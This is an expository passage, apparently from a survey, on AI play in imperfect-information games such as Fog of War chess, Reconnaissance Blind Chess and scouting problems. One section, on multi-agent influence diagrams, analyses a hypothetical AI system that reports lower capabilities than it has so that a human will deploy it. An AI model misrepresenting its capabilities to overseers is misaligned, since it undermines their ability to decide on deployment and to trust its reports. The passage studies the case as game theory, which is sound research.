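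Randomising can also save an endgame that looks lost. A king with two safe neighbouring squares can pick one at random and then step back and forth between them. An enemy king that comes close enough to attack will move into capture half the time. Stannat (2026) proves in *Fog of War Chess* that a king and rook, which always beat a lone king in ordinary chess if they move first, cannot force a win from some starting positions under fog. A king with a queen or two rooks still can. These results cover only guaranteed wins, so the side with one rook may still have a very good chance of winning.

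### Why a program cannot solve a position on its own

In ordinary chess, a program can analyse the current position and ignore how the game got there, but this fails in the bluffing game. Suppose a program plays the defender, faces a threat, and correctly assigns probability 3/4 to the attacker being strong. It loses 1 if it yields and an average of 1 if it fights, so every policy is equally good from this position alone, including always yielding. But if it always yields, weak attackers will learn to bluff every time. Fighting one threat in three is right because it affects the attacker's decision whether to bluff, which comes before the position arises.

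*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) makes the same point with a coin-matching game. One player scores 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose heads two-thirds of the time. If a program assumes its opponent plays this way, all of its own policies have the same expected score, so it may settle on one that does very badly if the opponent changes. Even a correct belief about equilibrium play is therefore unsafe if the program treats that play as fixed.

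Computer poker researchers found a way around this. Their programs start from a *blueprint*, a policy for the whole game worked out in advance, and refine it during play. For each refinement, the program builds a modified game in which the rival, knowing its own hidden information, can play on or exit. If the rival exits, it gets what it could have won against the blueprint.

In the bluffing game, suppose the blueprint fights one threat in three. A strong attacker can then win 4/3 and a weak one 0, so these are the exit payments. A new policy that fights with probability $f$ gives neither attacker a reason to play on only if

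$$1 + f \le \tfrac43 \quad\text{(strong)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 3f \le 0 \quad\text{(weak)}$$

The strong attacker's condition requires $f$ to be at most 1/3, and the weak attacker's requires it to be at least 1/3, so $f$ must be exactly 1/3. With the exit option, the program therefore recovers the one safe policy, which it could not find from its belief alone.

If the program solves the modified game exactly, this method's new policy is provably no more *exploitable* than the blueprint, meaning that a rival who knows which policy it faces can win no more against the new one than against the blueprint. Methods in this family helped the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

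### Common knowledge

The proof holds only if the modified game covers every situation the rival might be in, every situation the rival would think possible for the player in any of those situations, and so on. These situations form the *common-knowledge set*, the smallest set such that both players know the true situation is in it, both know that both know this, and so on without end.

This set can be far larger than what either player considers possible. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, describe a game that starts with a random whole number, for example from 1 to 100. One player, Ann, learns half the number rounded down, and the other, Ben, learns half the number rounded up.

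Suppose the number is 5. Ann learns 2, so she knows the number is 4 or 5. Ben learns 3, so he knows it is 5 or 6. Both know it isn't 1. But Ann thinks it may be 4, and in that case Ben would think it might be 3. If it were 3, Ann would think it might be 2, and if it were 2, Ben would think it might be 1. So it is not common knowledge that the number isn't 1. Similar chains reach every number up to 100, so the common-knowledge set is the whole game.

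Two-player Texas hold'em doesn't have this problem, because the only hidden facts are the two cards in each hand. One player can hold 1,326 possible hands, and the other can hold 1,225 once those two cards are gone. That makes about 1.6 million combined deals, which a computer can easily store. Poker-specific shortcuts reduce the work further, so that it grows with the number of hands one player could hold instead of the number of combined deals. Pluribus, a multiplayer poker program, would not have been feasible without these shortcuts.

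In Fog of War chess the moves themselves are hidden, and the common-knowledge set grows enormously. Zhang and Sandholm describe positions in which all sixteen pawns have advanced until they face each other in two unbroken rows. Each side can arrange its other pieces on the three rows behind its pawns in about two billion ways that the opponent cannot tell apart. Combining the two sides' arrangements gives a common-knowledge set of about $4 \times 10^{18}$ positions.

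The chains linking positions can also be long. Take two games in which each side has made two moves. In one, White's knights stand on c3 and h3 and Black has pawns on d5 and g5. In the other, White has a knight on f3 and a pawn on h3, while Black has a pawn on e5 and the queen on h4. A chain of nine steps connects these positions, and each step joins two positions that one of the players could not tell apart. If the first position is the real one, both players know that it isn't the second. They also know that they both know this, and the statement stays true with up to eight layers of "everyone knows that" but becomes false with the ninth. A search that covers the full common-knowledge set has to find such chains before it can start.

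### How Obscuro chooses a move

Obscuro avoids the problem by never building the common-knowledge set. On each turn it goes through these steps:

1. It updates its stored list of all the positions that fit what it has seen. In a sample of 1,000 games, the list held 17,264 positions on average.
2. It takes the tree of possible continuations from its previous turn and keeps what still fits. If fewer than 256 of the possible current positions are in the tree, it adds others at random until it has 256 or the list runs out. For each added position, it assumes that the opponent knows exactly where everything is.
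3. It discards positions that are too remote from what either player might currently believe. It keeps those it thinks possible itself and those that, as far as it knows, the opponent might think possible. In the number game, Ann would keep 4 and 5, along with 3 and 6 because Ben might be considering them, and drop the other 96.
4. It computes an approximate equilibrium for what remains, including an exit option for the opponent like the one in the poker programs. It does this by playing the reduced game against itself over and over. After each round it works out how much better each move would have done than its current mixture, and shifts probability towards the moves it most regrets not playing.
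5. Meanwhile it extends the tree. One side follows its current strategy while the other also tries moves that look unpromising, and the two swap roles after each extension. The ordinary chess engine Stockfish scores each new position as if both players could see the whole board.
6. When time runs out, it chooses a move. It may choose at random among up to three, but only if its strategy holds the opponent to the exit payments. Otherwise it plays the single most probable move. It also excludes any alternative that dropped out of the mixture at some point in the second half of its thinking time.

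The scoring in step 5 has the same flaw as the older Kriegspiel programs, which treated every sampled board as a game with nothing hidden. Obscuro makes this assumption only at the ends of its tree, which are more than ten moves ahead on average, counting both sides' moves. Before that point, the players in its analysis can bluff and hide. The assumption in step 2 is pessimistic, but it affects only the newly added positions.

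Obscuro picks the extra positions with equal probability, although some are much more likely than others. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that a model of the opponent's behaviour could improve this step.

### Matches and what each part contributed

Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program, the strongest before Obscuro, lost a ten-game match 9–1 to the top-rated human on chess.com's blitz list for the game. It often built a large advantage and then lost it in the endgame. Over 1,000 games, Obscuro scored 85.1% against that program, counting a draw as half a win.

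Obscuro then won 97 of 100 completed games against people with ratings from 1450 to 2006. Finally, it beat the top-ranked player of August 2024 by 16–4 over 20 games. That player had a night between the first ten games and the last ten to study Obscuro's play. Two equally strong players would finish with a score at least this lopsided only about once in 85 such matches. Obscuro ran on one desktop computer with a six-core processor.

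To find out which parts mattered, Zhang and Sandholm removed or replaced them one at a time and had the full program play each reduced version, with five seconds per move:

| Change to the reduced version | Games | Full Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| A simple count of pieces and visible squares replaces Stockfish's scores | 1,000 | 81.9% |
| No limit on randomising beyond excluding unstable moves | 1,000 | 70.2% |
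| Its own strategy stays fixed in positions that only the opponent might think possible | 1,000 | 58.0% |
| Both sides try unpromising moves when the tree grows | 10,000 | 53.3% |
| All the opponent's possible situations get equal weight in the exit option | 10,000 | 53.3% |

Much of Obscuro's strength therefore comes from ordinary chess knowledge. But the version with the simple count still scored 55% against the 2021 program, which used Stockfish to evaluate positions, so the new search added more strength than Stockfish's evaluation did.

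The gain from limiting randomness is consistent with the theory. Random play is part of the exact equilibrium, but Obscuro has only a few seconds to approximate it. Some of the moves in its mixture are there because the calculation hasn't converged, and playing them even occasionally can lose a piece. The researchers didn't report a version that never randomises, so the test doesn't measure how much the remaining randomness helps.

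More thinking time helped less and less. The slower version scored 56.4% when thinking time doubled from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second, but only 52.3% when it doubled from eight seconds to sixteen.

### No general guarantee

The proof that the poker method is safe no longer holds when remote positions are discarded. Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 paper showed how the earlier version of their method could fail. In their example, a player learns a random number from 1 to 100 that doesn't affect the payoffs, then plays heads or tails against an opponent who doesn't know the number and wins if the coins match. The blueprint plays heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, which is close to the ideal 50%.

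Suppose the program sees 37 and refines its play. It treats its policy for the other 99 numbers as fixed, finds that it plays heads slightly too often overall, and corrects this by always playing tails on 37. It would make the same correction after seeing any other number, so it ends up always playing tails, and an opponent who also always plays tails wins every time.

Obscuro can revise its policy for those other situations too, but Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that it still has no guarantee in the worst case. They defend it on several grounds:

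- The poker guarantee says only that play gets no worse than the blueprint. Obscuro's blueprint is whatever remains of its previous turn's analysis, which is often poor, so a promise to do no worse would be worth little.
- Other researchers have developed a safe version of the method, but it would tie Obscuro closely to that poor blueprint. It would also drop the positions that only the opponent might think possible, and with them the chance to plan long bluffs.
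- The method usually works in practice. In 2021 they tested the earlier version on nine variants of small card, dice and board games, starting from deliberately weakened blueprints. It made the policy less exploitable in all nine. The one increase came in an artificial game built from the number example with Ann and Ben.

Later experiments suggest that a formal safety guarantee can matter less than it seems. Kubicek and colleagues compared several search methods that start from a learned policy. In small games with a strong starting policy, the method with the safety proof sometimes made play slightly more exploitable, because the proof assumes an exact solution and the program had only an approximate one. In larger games, a method without the proof often won by more.

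But a program can win matches and still be easy to exploit. Fog of War chess is too large for anyone to calculate how much a perfect opponent could win from Obscuro. The best human player, who lost 16–4, couldn't find a serious weakness in 20 games and one night of study. Someone who could play thousands of practice games against the program might find one.

### Modelling what the rival believes

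Obscuro doesn't try to work out whom it is playing. Its near-equilibrium play limits what a strong opponent can win, but can involve needless risks against a weak one. In one endgame where it was slightly behind, Obscuro gave up a rook for an even chance of capturing the king at once. That was probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but a weak one would probably have lost the endgame without the gamble.

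The alternative is to model the particular rival, including what it believes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, argue that equilibria are a poor general guide, since a game may have several, and since they don't tell a player what to do when the other side departs from equilibrium. They propose the *interactive POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a single agent that cannot see the whole state. The interactive version adds a model of the other agent to the things the agent is uncertain about:

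$$IS_{i,0} = S, \qquad IS_{i,\ell} = S \times M_{j,\ell-1}$$

$S$ is the set of physical states, such as positions on a board. $M_{j,\ell-1}$ is a set of possible models of agent $j$, each of which can include $j$'s goals and beliefs. At level 0, agent $i$ has beliefs only about the physical world and treats $j$'s actions as noise. At level 1, it also has beliefs about what a level-0 rival believes, and at each higher level it models a rival who reasons one level below it.

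The Bayes filter described earlier needs an estimate of how likely the rival is to make each move. An interactive POMDP calculates this by solving the rival's decision problem from the rival's point of view. It must then estimate what the rival probably saw after the move and how that would have changed the rival's beliefs.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which one door hides a tiger and another hides a prize. Opening the prize door scores 10 points and opening the tiger's door scores −100. Listening loses 1 point, and the growl comes from the correct side 85% of the time. Two agents play at once, each hearing its own growls. When either one opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door, so the growls the other agent heard earlier no longer help it find the tiger. Its only warning is a creak, which is also unreliable.

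An agent that treats its neighbour as noise might assume that each door has a 10% chance of opening every turn. An agent that models its neighbour's beliefs can predict the neighbour's actions better. If the neighbour looks only one step ahead, it should open a door only when it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl makes it 85% sure, and two matching growls make it 97% sure, so it will almost certainly listen for the first two turns. On the third turn it has about a 75% chance of opening a door, which is the chance that its first two growls match. The modelling agent can therefore predict how long the growls it has heard itself will remain useful.

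The computation this requires grows quickly. If an agent considers $M$ models at each of $\ell$ levels, it has to solve on the order of $M^\ell$ single-agent problems, so ten models and three levels mean about a thousand. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) describes the recursion behind this growth. To infer what another agent believes, a program has to simulate that agent's planning, which itself requires inference.

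### When the players disagree about the game

Players can also be wrong about which game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) models this with multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), graphs that show which events, decisions and payoffs affect one another. Each player has its own diagram of the game, which may be wrong, and its own beliefs about the other players' diagrams. The paper drops the usual assumption in Harsanyi's method that all players start from the same probabilities.

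In one example, a human decides whether to deploy an AI system that has high capabilities with probability 10% and low capabilities otherwise. The human can see the system's capabilities and wants to deploy it only if it reports them truthfully. The system gains 1 if the human deploys it and loses 1 otherwise. But it wrongly believes that the human can't see its capabilities and that the human wants to deploy only a weak system.

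The solution starts from the innermost belief and works outwards. The system imagines a human who expects truthful reports and deploys it whenever it reports low capabilities, so its best reply is always to report low capabilities. The real human foresees this and deploys the system only when the report is true. A highly capable system therefore hides its capabilities and stays undeployed, though an honest report would have got it deployed. The system's average payoff is 0.8 instead of 1. It knew its own capabilities perfectly and lost payoff only because it was wrong about what the human knew and wanted.

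A standard Nash equilibrium allows odd behaviour in such cases. The human is certain that the imagined game isn't real, so their policy for it can be anything, even random, without breaking the equilibrium. Yet the system bases its decision on that policy. Solving from the inside out avoids this because every imagined player has to respond sensibly to its own beliefs.

### How deep the nesting needs to go

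More levels of reasoning don't always bring a player closer to equilibrium. In the bluffing game, if an attacker threatens only when it is strong, the defender should always yield. A weak attacker should then always bluff, the defender should respond by always fighting, and a weak attacker should respond to that by never bluffing. These four steps lead back to the attacker's original strategy, so no number of steps reaches the equilibrium rate of one bluff in three.

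An agent does best when it reasons one step further than its actual rival. A weak attacker facing a defender who always yields can gain 1 by bluffing. If it reasons two steps further and expects a fight, it retreats and gets nothing. But Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that an agent limited to any fixed number of levels can fail to predict a rival that reasons more deeply. No agent can avoid this by modelling every level, because it would have to model the rival's model of itself, and so on without end.

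Obscuro's results suggest that a shallow cut-off can be enough, at least in chess. Obscuro considers the positions its opponent might think possible and ignores more remote ones, even though chains of nine steps exist after each side has made only two moves. Zhang and Sandholm did not report a version with a deeper cut-off, which might play better.

People seldom reason very deeply about what others think. *Logic in the Lab* (2013) describes reasoning about facts as zero-order, reasoning about another person's view of the facts as first-order, and reasoning about that person's view of someone else's thoughts as second-order. Children and adults both have trouble with second-order reasoning in games. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) reports an experiment in which people made the best choice only about 60% of the time in games that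 required second-order reasoning, even after many rounds. In simulations by De Weerd and colleagues, second-order agents earned more than first-order ones, which earned more than zero-order ones. The same group had people play a repeated negotiation game against a program without telling them it was one. People used second-order reasoning much more often when the program did too.

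## Scouting: when information is worth its cost

A player under fog can also use a move, a unit or some time to scout. A unit sent across the map to look at a rival's base can't defend its own base in the meantime, so the player has to decide whether the information is worth the trip.

### The value of an observation

The *value of information* is the gain in expected payoff from choosing after an observation instead of before it. For a hidden state $s$, an action $a$, an observation $o$ and a payoff $r$, it is

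$$V = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(a,s)\mid o\big]\Big] - \max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(a,s)\big]$$

In the first term, the player picks the best action for each possible observation. In the second, it has to pick one action for all of them.

Suppose a rival rushes, meaning it attacks early, with probability 0.3. Otherwise it expands by founding a second base. The player can defend or expand:

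| Player's choice | Rival rushes (30%) | Rival expands (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend | 1 | −0.2 | 0.16 |
| Expand | −1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Scout perfectly, then choose | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

Without scouting, the player's best choice is to defend, which gives an expected payoff of 0.16. A perfect scout raises this to 0.65, so the scout is worth up to 0.49. The whole gain comes from games in which the rival expands, because a player without a scout would have defended against the rush anyway.

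Real scouts miss things. If a scout spots a rush with probability $d$ and never reports one that isn't there, a player who expands after every empty report averages $0.05 + 0.6d$. At $d = 0.8$ that is 0.53, and the scout is worth 0.37. If $d$ is below about 0.18, the scout is worth nothing. An empty report may make a rush less likely, but it is still likely enough that the player should defend, and an observation that can't change the player's choice has no value.

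This definition suits a player who cares only about the average payoff. For a player who minds risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the increase in expected utility from the most the player should pay for the information.

### When the rival expects a scout

The 0.3 depends on the rival's behavior, which may change if the rival expects to be scouted. Suppose the rival loses whatever the player gains. If scouting is impossible, in equilibrium the rival rushes in about 26% of games, and the player averages 0.11. If the player scouts perfectly in every game and the rival knows it, a rush gives the player 1 and an expansion only 0.5, so the rival never rushes. The player then averages 0.5, which makes scouting worth 0.39.

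But now every scouting report is the same. A player that relied on its own records would conclude that rushes never happen and that scouting has no value, so it would stop scouting. The rival could then start rushing again.

If each scout lowers the player's payoff by 0.1 and the rival can't tell whether one is coming, both sides randomise. In equilibrium, the player scouts in three out of four games and expands blindly in the rest, while the rival rushes in one out of twenty. If the rival rushed more often, the player would do better to scout every time.

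The rival can also interfere with the report. It can hide its army off the scout's path, so that the player expands into a rush and gets −1 instead of 1. Or it can show the scout a few soldiers and then expand, so that the player defends unnecessarily and gets −0.2 instead of 0.5. A player who suspects either trick should trust reports less, which lowers the value of scouting. In *Reconnaissance Blind Multi-Chess*, Newman, Richardson and colleagues (2016) expect each side in a war to use both tricks, countering the other's reconnaissance by deception and by denying access.

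When one side's gain is the other's loss, extra information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff, even if the rival knows about it, but in other games it can. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) gives the example of games with a first-mover advantage, where seeing the first move hurts the second mover. Suppose two players want the same castle and a clash would ruin both. If the second player can see that the first has committed its army, the second has to give way. The first player knows this, so it commits at once.

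### A chess game with a chosen look

Newman and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (JHU/APL) designed the chess variant that became Reconnaissance Blind Chess as a test bed for managing military sensors. Under JHU/APL's *Game Rules*, a player can't see the opponent's pieces. Before each move, the player picks a three-by-three area of the board and learns exactly what stands there. The opponent doesn't find out where the player looked. Both players learn when a capture happens, but the capturing player doesn't learn which piece it took, and the other player doesn't learn which piece took it. A player may pass instead of moving. As in Fog of War chess, a player wins by capturing the king.

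Looking doesn't use up a move, but the player can look at only one of 36 possible areas each turn, and so gives up seeing the others. The information also goes out of date quickly, because an enemy piece can enter an area the turn after the player checks it.

In reconnaissance blind chess, unlike in Fog of War chess, a player who knew the whole position still wouldn't know what the opponent had seen. *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Markowitz, Gardner and Llorens, 2018) estimates that the opponent could have made about 78 billion sequences of looks after only seven turns. This matters for choosing a move, because a player who assumes that the opponent has seen everything will never try a surprise attack, while assuming that the opponent has seen nothing leads to reckless risks.

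The private looks also make many search methods impractical. In *The Machine Reconnaissance Blind Chess Tournament of NeurIPS 2022*, Gardner, Perrotta and colleagues (2023) judge that Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 method would be impractical here even if it kept only the situations the player itself thinks possible.

### Where strong programs look

An obvious rule is to look where doing so is expected to rule out the most positions. Markowitz and colleagues tested this rule with two programs that differed only in where they looked. Both stored every possible position, used the chess engine Stockfish to find the best move in each, and played the move that came up most often. MHTBot followed the rule, looking where the expected number of remaining positions was lowest. PredictorBot looked where the opponent's strongest moves would land, based on Stockfish's top five moves in up to 512 positions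 that the opponent might have faced.

PredictorBot won 45 of its 50 games against MHTBot, although it usually had more possible positions to consider. Most of the positions it failed to rule out were ones a strong opponent would have avoided. The result somewhat overstates PredictorBot's strength, because MHTBot also chose its moves with Stockfish and was therefore easy to predict.

StrangeFish2, which won the 2022 tournament, comes close to calculating the value of information directly. Ecosyste.ms' *reconchess-strangefish2*, a copy of the program's documentation, describes the procedure:

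1. Score every move in every possible position, or in as large a random sample as time allows.
2. For each area it could look at, group the positions by what it would see there.
3. For each group, find the move with the best expected result.
4. Average these results according to how likely each group is, and look at the area with the highest average.

These steps compute the first term of the formula for $V$. The second term is the same for every area, so the program can ignore it. StrangeFish2 also considers how many positions a look would rule out, but gives this less weight.

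The program's record suggests that this works. JHU/APL and its partners held tournaments in 2019, 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the first, the original StrangeFish won 464 games and lost 40, according to JHU/APL's *RBC Tournament History*. *The First International Competition in Machine Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Gardner, Lowman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the top two of the 22 programs reduced the number of possible positions less than some others did. Fianchetto took first place in the second tournament and won 91% of its games, according to *The Second NeurIPS Tournament of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Perrotta, Gardner and colleagues, 2022).

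In 2022, 18 programs played 9,180 games. JHU/APL's *NeurIPS 2022 Tournament* lists 905 wins, 105 losses and 10 draws for StrangeFish2. The 2023 paper gives the median number of positions each program still considered possible after looking:

| Program | Place | Where it looked | Median positions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrangeFish2 | 1 | Where its next move should turn out best | 32 |
| ROOKie | 5 | Where the remaining positions should agree most on a move | 29 |
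| Oracle | 6 | At possible checks, otherwise where the fewest positions should remain | 16 |
| trout | 11 | At recent or planned captures, otherwise at random | 214 |
| random | 15 | Anywhere | 2,278 |

Oracle had half as many positions to consider as StrangeFish2 but lost their match 46–13, with one draw. SomeRegret had the fewest, 13, and finished tenth, although forfeited games lowered its rating. The top eight programs all had a median below 35, so knowing very little is clearly bad, but below that level, having fewer positions didn't reliably mean finishing higher.

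The number of possible positions is also a crude measure of uncertainty. As the 2023 paper points out, a player has less doubt with ten possible positions, one of them 99% likely, than with two equally likely ones. The tournaments also compared whole programs, so how StrangeFish2 scored positions may have mattered as much as where it looked.

A later program, Scorca, is a partial counterexample. In *Knowledge Modelling, Strategy Designing, and Agent Engineering for Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, Stöhr, Wang and Huang compared rules for choosing where to look by replaying old games and counting the positions that remained possible under each rule. A rule based on the opponent's predicted moves, much like PredictorBot's, left about ten times as many positions as a rule of looking where the contents of the squares were most uncertain. Scorca uses the second rule. It beat StrangeFish2 in seven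 of ten test games and reached second place on the public leaderboard in October 2023.

Scorca, however, gives some uncertainties more weight than others. It considers only positions that likely moves could have produced, and it gives an enemy king thirty times the weight of a pawn. Its chess engine also mattered a great deal, since a version with a weaker engine lost all ten games against the original.

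### Moves that depend on not being seen

Where one player looks affects which of the other's attacks can succeed. The organisers of the 2022 tournament entered a simple program called "attacker", which picks one of four scripted attacks on the enemy king at random and makes no further moves if the attack fails. An opponent who looks in the right place can easily stop the attack. The program still won 417 of its 1,020 games, including 14 of 60 against ROOKie, which finished fifth, but it lost all 60 against StrangeFish2.

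Obscuro was losing one of its games against the top-ranked human at Fog of War chess, so it sent its queen on a long trip around the board to hunt the enemy king, leaving its own king undefended. It won, though Zhang and Sandholm note that Black could easily have defended or counterattacked if it had known what was coming.

Passing can also hide information from an opponent. A player can almost never confirm that its opponent passed, so it has to keep considering every move the opponent could have made. When Markowitz and colleagues made a randomly moving program pass more often, MHTBot generally had more positions to consider. But passing gives up the chance to improve one's own position, and this test didn't measure whether it wins games.

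Predictable players are easy to scout, so even a player that can see everything should vary its moves. Markowitz and colleagues' PerfectInfoBot could see the whole board and always played Stockfish's first choice. PredictorBot could therefore look in the right places, and it drew all 25 games as White but lost all 25 as Black.

Programs can also adapt their scouting to the opponent. When its opponent has an aggressive record, Fianchetto looks more often for attacks that it rates as improbable. In the rush example, this would mean replacing 0.3 with a different number for each opponent.

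### A game about information alone

In most games, it is hard to tell whether a player moved to learn something, to hide something or to win material. Murphy designed InfoChess, a chess variant without captures, so that players move only to gain or hide information. On each of its 25 turns, a player moves one non-king piece, then the king, and then scores points equal to the probability it assigns to the enemy king's true square. All pieces move one square at a time, but rooks and bishops see along whole lines, and pawns block the opponent's view.

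Several of Murphy's programs choose the move with the greatest expected *information gain*, which is the drop in the entropy of their belief about where the king is. If the king is equally likely to be on any of four squares, the entropy is 2 bits. A move that reveals one of these squares has a one in four chance of locating the king, which reduces the entropy to zero. Otherwise, three squares remain and the entropy is about 1.58 bits. The average entropy after the move is 1.19 bits, so the expected gain is 0.81 bits. A move that reveals three squares gains the full 2 bits, because if all three are empty, the king must be on the fourth.

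Murphy compared six programs:

| Program | Ordinary pieces | King | Belief about the enemy king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Random | Equal for all fogged squares |
| VisMax | Reveal the most new squares | Random | Equal for all fogged squares |
| BeliefMax | Gain the most information | Random | Learned |
| HidingVisMax | Reveal the most new squares | Hides | Equal for all fogged squares |
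| HidingBeliefMax | Gain the most information | Hides | Learned |
| Reinforcement learner | Learned | Learned | Learned |

Hiding the king lowered the opponent's score. HidingBeliefMax, which combined hiding with a learned belief, was the best of the five hand-written programs. VisMax moved its pawns more often than Random, because a pawn move reveals several squares near home. Programs with a learned belief about the king moved pawns much less often.

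The reinforcement learner beat all five, so always choosing the most informative next move isn't the best policy, even in a game scored only on information. However, 70% of its training games were against these same five programs. Its toughest opponent was BeliefMax, which moves its king at random, not HidingBeliefMax. Murphy suspects that the learner had learned to exploit the hiding programs, because a king that always goes to the best hiding place is less random.

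The scoring rule rewards overstating confidence, which may affect these comparisons. A player who thinks the king is on one square with 60% probability and on another with 40% scores 0.52 on average by reporting those numbers, but 0.60 by putting 100% on the first square. Murphy's programs report their actual beliefs, so they score lower than they could with the same beliefs.

### Paying an agent to look

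A learning agent that gets a reward only for winning has to discover scouting by itself. This is hard, because a scout costs something at once and helps only if the agent already knows how to use the report. One remedy is an *information bonus*, an extra reward for reducing uncertainty:

$$r'_t = r_t + \beta\,\big(H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the game's own reward, $H(b_t)$ is the entropy of the agent's belief at turn $t$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus.

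A bonus can help where calculating the value of one look at a time fails. In the rush example, a scout with a 15% chance of spotting a rush is worth nothing. Two such scouts that succeed or fail independently have a 28% chance that at least one spots the rush, and together they are worth about 0.06. A program that values each scout separately would never send the first one, but a bonus would reward it for sending that scout.

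A bonus for information rewards every bit equally, regardless of its value to the player. Learning whether the rival is rushing removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty and is worth up to 0.49 to the player. The bonus is more than three times as large for learning which of eight fields a rival's worker is standing in, which removes 3 bits but may be worth nothing. VisMax showed the same problem on a small scale when its pawn moves revealed squares where the enemy king was unlikely to be.

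Moving targets make this worse. If the bonus counts every drop in uncertainty but not the rises in between, an agent can repeatedly let an army disappear into the fog and collect the bonus for finding it again. The formula above avoids this by subtracting the rises, so the bonuses over a whole game add up to $\beta$ times the net drop in entropy. A related failure in reinforcement learning is the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for encountering something unexpected stops exploring and watches a screen of random images.

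There is little evidence on whether bonuses for gaining information help in these games. StrangeFish2 gives extra points to moves that should rule out possible positions, such as a rook move through squares that may be occupied, but its documentation reports no test without the bonus. The "entropy bonus" used to train the InfoChess learner rewarded varied moves, not information.

Agents can also seek information without being given a bonus for it. Murphy cites OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments as a case where this behavior emerged in training. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025) obtained it through planning alone. In the paper's game of tag, each player's camera points in the direction the player is moving, so a player has to head toward a place to look at it. "Active" players consider what they might see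 later and how they would respond, while "passive" ones don't. An active evader first turns to check where the pursuer is and then runs the other way. A passive one runs away from the average of the pursuer's possible positions.

Against a passive evader, active planning lowered a measure of the pursuer's distance from the evader from 12.6 to 10.0. That difference could be due to chance, since there were only 20 trials and the standard errors were above 1, but active planning helped in nearly every comparison across three versions of the game. The exception was the evader in a version with obstacles to hide behind, which did slightly worse with active planning.

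## Agents that learn to play under fog without listing possibilities

A neural network can learn to play under fog without storing possible positions or giving them probabilities. It chooses each move directly from a summary of what the player has seen. The strongest Generals.io program works this way. The strongest Stratego program combines such a network with an explicit guess about the hidden pieces.

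### What a memory has to keep

A recurrent neural network reads observations in order and carries a list of numbers, its memory, from one turn to the next. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, point out that this has the same form as the Bayes filter:

$$m_t = u(m_{t-1},\ a_{t-1},\ o_t), \qquad b_t = f(b_{t-1},\ a_{t-1},\ o_t)$$

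Here $m_t$ is the memory, $b_t$ is the belief, $a_{t-1}$ is the player's last action and $o_t$ is the new observation. Someone has to write the filter $f$ in advance, while the agent learns the update $u$ from experience.

If the rival's policy is fixed, a correct belief contains everything in the player's record that bears on its best choice, but an agent can often choose just as well while remembering much less. In the earlier example of a rival that may rush, defending is better whenever the probability of a rush is above about 26%. If that is the only decision left, the agent needs to remember only whether the probability is above that threshold, not whether it is 30% or 90%.

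Lambrechts and colleagues tested what trained networks keep in memory. In one set of tasks, an agent has to remember a sign from the start of a maze until it reaches a junction. In the other, it crosses a mountain with an unreliable reading of its own position. They computed the belief separately and measured its *mutual information* with the network's memory, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. During training, the mutual information rose for variables that mattered to the agent's choices and fell for the others. Agents whose memory shared more information with the belief also scored higher. None of the tasks has a rival, so the study doesn't show that a network can track a belief that depends on another player's strategy.

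A reward that comes only at the end of a game is a weak guide to what an agent should remember. *SkyNet* describes a program for Skyjo, a card game in which many cards lie face down. During training, the program also has to predict who will win and how the players will rank. At its best, it won 75.3% of 1,000 games against the same program trained without these extra tasks, although it was weaker early in training. The tasks don't include predicting the hidden cards, so the higher win rate doesn't prove that the network tracked them.

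### Self-play and why it can go in circles

In self-play, an agent learns from games against itself. Training repeats a short loop:

1. The network plays many games against itself, drawing each move at random from the probabilities it gives.
2. For each move, the program estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the game went than the network had predicted.
3. It changes the network so that moves with a positive advantage become more likely and moves with a negative one less likely.
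4. It plays new games with the changed network.

A common version, Proximal Policy Optimization, limits how much each update changes the agent's policy. In the Generals.io agent, raising a move's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further gain in the training objective.

Under fog, the right mix of moves depends on the opponent's mix, and in self-play the opponent changes whenever the learner does. The bluffing game from earlier shows the result. Let $q$ be the rate at which weak attackers bluff and $f$ the rate at which the defender fights. If each side keeps adjusting its rate in the direction that improves its own result, then

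$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{1-3f}{2}, \qquad \frac{df}{dt} = \frac{3q-1}{2}$$

As in the earlier chain of best replies, each side's change prompts the other to change, so the two rates circle the equilibrium, where both are 1/3, without getting closer to it. A real program learns in separate steps, and each step widens the circle.

A pull towards some fixed policy damps the cycle. For example, subtracting $\alpha(q-\tfrac12)$ from the first equation and $\alpha(f-\tfrac12)$ from the second pulls each rate towards 50% and turns the circle into an inward spiral. With $\alpha = 0.3$, learning settles at 31% bluffing and 37% fighting. With $\alpha = 0.03$, it settles more slowly, at 33.0% and 33.7%. A program can therefore start with a strong pull, which makes learning stable but the result slightly wrong, and gradually weaken it.

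Averaging also helps. The current pair of rates never reaches the equilibrium, but each rate averages exactly 1/3 over one full circuit. Keeping older opponents in training helps too, because an agent that can no longer counter them will lose games. For this reason, *SkyNet* draws 70% of its self-play opponents from the current network and 30% from earlier versions.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

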